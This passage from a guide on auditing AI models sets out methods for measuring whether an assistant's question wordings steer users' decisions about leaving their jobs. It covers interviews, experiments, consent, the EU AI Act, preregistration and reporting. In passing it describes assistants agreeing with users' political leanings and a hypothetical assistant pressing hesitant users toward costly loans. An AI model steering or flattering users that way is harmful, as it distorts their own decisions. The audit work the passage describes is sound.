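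| Follow-up some weeks later | The same users, of whom perhaps 1,090 reply | The gap has grown |

An auditor with a validated simulator can use it after the checklist to help decide which pairs go forward.

The pilot provides transcripts for the coders and tests the software. With 200 exchanges per wording, the coders can estimate the frequency of a behavior that occurs in 15 percent of them to within about 5 percentage points. Pilot users shouldn't take part in the main experiment.

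The interviews take the most staff time, about 90 hours, even with only five per wording. Rothgeb and colleagues describe nine per round as common in survey laboratories. That number probably partly reflects US law, which requires agencies to get clearance before they put similar questions to ten or more members of the public. Participants are the other big expense. An auditor on a small budget could test just wordings A and B, with 10 interviews and 780 users in the experiment. That would show whether the choice between the two matters, but not which of them causes any difference.

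Clearing a wording takes more people than this. With the margin cut to 2.4 points to allow for the effect of the earlier rating, an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is zero requires, in each arm,

$$1{,}190 \times \left(\frac{3}{2.4}\right)^2 \times 0.36 \approx 670$$

users, or about 2,680 for all four arms. The 0.36 is the saving from the earlier rating, at a correlation of 0.8.

### Going back a step

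When the coders find a problem with a question, the auditor can start by asking them about it. DeMaio, Rothgeb and Hess, in *Improving Survey Quality Through Pretesting*, recommend having coders write comments as they go. In the pretest of a food survey, only 70 percent of respondents gave a usable answer to a question about spending at supermarkets. The coders' notes showed that this was because the question ended by telling people to leave out things like pet food and cigarettes, and some responded to that part by saying that they didn't smoke. If the notes don't explain a problem with an assistant's question, a few more interviews may.

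Rewriting a question doesn't guarantee an improvement. Yan and colleagues summarize a follow-up to the study of 83 questions. In it, researchers rewrote faulty questions and tried both versions in a telephone survey. The pretests had predicted well which questions would cause trouble, but the new versions didn't significantly reduce missing answers or the problems that coders observed. Interviewers thought the new versions were easier for respondents but harder to administer. In another study, three teams each revised a questionnaire after cognitive interviews, and only one team's revision had fewer problems than the original.

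A reworded question therefore needs its own interviews and its own experiment with new people. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard A2* similarly requires a new pretest whenever staff make substantive changes to a questionnaire. If the experiment is inconclusive, the auditor should keep the wording and recruit more users. The registered plan should specify how many more.

### When the methods disagree

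Suppose three of five interviewees say that wording A ("What would staying another year cost you?") felt like advice to resign. The experiment then shows a gap of 0.5 points between A and B, and the 90 percent interval, from −1.3 to 2.3, is inside the margin.

Several things could explain this. Opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the average, so the auditor should check the spread of ratings. Both wordings may have had the same effect, so the auditor should also check how they compare with the prompt to think. Or the interviewer's probes may have led people to think of the question as advice.

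Written probes can test that last possibility. If users who got A say much more often than users who got B that they felt they were supposed to name a large cost, the pressure the interviewees described was real. The auditor shouldn't compare the ratings of users who felt pushed with those of users who didn't, because people who are unhappy at work may be quicker to hear the question as advice to leave.

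If none of this turns up a hidden shift, the most likely explanation is that people noticed the push and discounted it. The report should then state that users felt steered and that any shift in their conclusions was smaller than the margin. The developer still has a good reason to reword the question, because users who feel steered may stop trusting the assistant, and adding "if anything" is easy.

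The reverse case, in which nobody in the interviews feels pushed but the experiment shows a gap of 5 points, is more serious, and the auditor should believe the experiment. People often can't tell what influenced them, as the participants in the voice experiment on feminism showed. The interviews and the reasons users list afterwards may still explain how the wording works, but a developer can't cite a lack of complaints in interviews as evidence against a measured shift. The same applies to a checklist that flags no problems, transcripts that show no signs of pressure, or simulated users whose conclusions didn't change.

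### What developers and outsiders can do

A developer can insert wording A into the deployed assistant, change the system prompt for some users and not others, and invite people to take part just after they mention resigning. It can also code its own logs, with users' consent. But the developer has an interest in the result and can quietly drop an audit that goes badly. Registering the plan publicly before the experiment and having someone outside the company analyze the data both make that harder.

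An outside auditor can message the public product and record its questions, but can't control which question a participant gets. The auditor can build a copy of the assistant on the same model and assign question wordings within it, but the result then applies to the copy, and the real product may follow up differently. Alternatively, the auditor can randomly assign people to discuss their decision with the public assistant or to do something else. This tests the real product but can't isolate the effect of any one question.

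Recruitment is also harder for outsiders. At the 5 percent rate assumed earlier, they would have to screen about 40,000 adults to find the 1,990 people needed for the pilot, interviews and experiment in the table. A developer could remove most of these obstacles by giving outside auditors a fixed version of the assistant, its system prompt and a way to insert question wordings. Until then, outsiders can more easily document which questions an assistant asks, and whom it asks, than measure a small shift in users' conclusions.

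### Consent from live users

Survey researchers sometimes run what Presser and colleagues call an "undeclared" pretest, in which respondents don't know they are helping to test a questionnaire. The equivalent for an assistant would be to give users different wordings without telling them. This is hard to defend when the question bears on a personal decision. Suppose wording A raises the share of users who resign within a month from 10 to 13 percent. In an arm of 390 people, about 12 would have resigned because of the wording they were given.

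A developer has to pick some wording, and giving an untested one to everyone would affect far more people than a test would. This is a good reason to test, but the test doesn't have to be secret. The developer can ask people to take part and then randomly assign wordings among those who agree. This keeps the arms comparable, although the result may not hold for people who would have refused. As with reading transcripts, the developer needs to ask people directly rather than rely on the app's terms of service.

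The notice can borrow from the Census Bureau's standard, which requires the bureau to tell survey respondents why it is collecting the information, how it will use it, whether answering is voluntary and how it protects confidentiality. For this test, the notice should add that the assistant's questions may affect how people think about their decision. That may make users wary and the measured shifts smaller than they would be in ordinary use. The auditor should accept this limitation and state it in the report. After the test, the auditor can tell users which wordings were included.

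Some further limits seem reasonable:

- The test includes only wordings that the developer would be willing to give to everyone.
- It leaves out users who seem to be in distress or who have to decide within days, such as the one whose job offer expires on Friday.
- Everyone sees the balanced question before the test is over.
- Someone who isn't running the experiment watches for harm and can stop it.

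### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The wording of a question could in principle be such a technique. Wording A on its own would probably not meet all of these conditions, even if an experiment showed that it shifts ratings by a few points. An assistant instructed to ask hesitant users loaded questions until they take out an expensive loan would come much closer. An audit could provide evidence that the questions changed what people did, but a regulator or court would have to judge whether they impaired anyone's ability to decide and whether the harm was significant.

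### Fixing the version and the target in advance

An AI product can change between the planning of an audit and its publication. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) shows how to handle this. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems to find out whether their answers on topics such as abortion depended on the political views the user had revealed. He fixed the systems, scripts, scoring method and number of conversations in a public registration on July 2, before collecting data. Under the registered selection rule, each system had to be the developer's most recent generally available one. The audit used a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so readers know exactly which version gave the answers.

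The audit used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Timoneda's access to Fable 5 would have ended before data collection did. The registration records this reason. Two later amendments, both dated and made before the main analysis, corrected the choice of one model and raised the number of conversations per condition from 3 to 50.

Timoneda also registered targets. On abortion, an answer between 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 counted as neutral, and on climate change the target was 10, in line with the scientific consensus. The registration also included rules for awkward cases, such as counting an answer that Catalonia's status should be resolved within the constitutional framework as leaning against independence. An audit of reflection questions would similarly register its equivalence margin and a rule for shifts that go in opposite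 directions for different users.

The earlier study covers only part of what such an audit needs. Its users were scripts, so it measured the systems' answers but not their effect on anyone's conclusions. Timoneda also accessed the three closed systems through their developers' programming interfaces, where answers may differ from those in the consumer apps.

### When results expire

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. A new system prompt can change which questions the assistant asks. A new model can change both the questions and what the assistant says after the user answers, so even a question with the same wording may have a different effect. An assistant that remembers months of complaints about a manager may also ask about the costs of staying far more often than it would in a fresh chat. A sample collected with memory turned off would miss this, so the auditor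 can set up test accounts with invented histories, some full of complaints and some full of praise for the job, and collect 100 replies from each.

An update can also change how an assistant treats some users without changing its average position. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok 3 tended to go along with both liberal and conservative users on abortion. Grok 4.3 stopped doing so with liberals but continued with conservatives, while its average position stayed flat. An auditor who repeats a test after an update should therefore again compare users who lean toward leaving with users who lean toward staying.

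Repeating the whole audit after every update would be too expensive, but collecting another 400 replies is cheap. In the invented sample, wording A came up 46 times in 400 replies. If it came up 70 times in 400 after an update, a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02), and the auditor would have reason to return to the checklist and perhaps to the interviews. If the mix of questions stays the same but the model is new, a small pilot can show whether the follow-up questions have become more one-sided. A claim that a wording causes no shift above the margin needs a new experiment when the model changes. Outsiders may not hear about a change, so they should collect replies on a regular schedule.

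### What the report should contain

US government surveys already have reporting rules that an audit can adapt. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal statistics, set standards for cognitive interviews in 2016. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum* requires a final report with the methods, results and conclusions, and an analysis that an outsider can trace back to the original interviews. The Census Bureau's standard requires enough documentation to replicate the testing, including input files and the version of any software. Neither applies to AI companies. Taken together and adapted, they suggest that a report on an assistant's questions should include:

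- the purpose of the audit, who paid for it, and who could have stopped its publication
- the dates, the model version, the memory settings, and the system prompt or a statement that the auditor couldn't see it
- the opening messages, the number of replies, and how often each wording came up
- how many people the auditor wanted and how many took part, how they were recruited, what they were told, and how many left each arm
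- the interview guide, the coding instructions, and every prompt given to a language model
- any changes made during testing, and any departures from the registered plan
- each gap with its interval and the margin beside it, the spread of ratings, and separate results for users who lean each way
- findings that don't fit the main conclusion, including disagreements between methods

OMB advises interviewers to stop once further interviews no longer produce new information, but five interviews are too few to tell whether that point has been reached. The report should give the number of interviews, even if the interviewers found no problems.

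The Census Bureau generally doesn't accept expert review as a pretest, and OMB doesn't allow agencies to treat such a review as interview data. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't describe a language model's review or a set of simulated interviews as testing with users.

OMB also asks for illustrative quotations. If the auditor paraphrases them to protect users' privacy, an independent reviewer can check the paraphrases against the recordings. OMB requires agencies that cite their interviews to make the full report public, and a developer that cites the audit in its publicity should do the same.

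A short, invented summary at the front of such a report could read:

We tested the assistant from November 2 to 27, with memory off and the model and system prompt that were in use on November 2. Among users thinking of leaving their jobs, those who got wording A rated themselves 5 points out of 100 more likely to leave than those who got wording B (95 percent interval 2.9 to 7.1). We had decided in advance that a shift under 3 points was small enough to ignore, and this one is probably larger. Three weeks later the gap was 2 points among those who replied, and we can't tell whether it had disappeared (interval −0.5 to 4.5). Three of the five people we interviewed about wording A took it as advice to leave. The developer changed the system prompt on December 1, and we haven't tested the new version.
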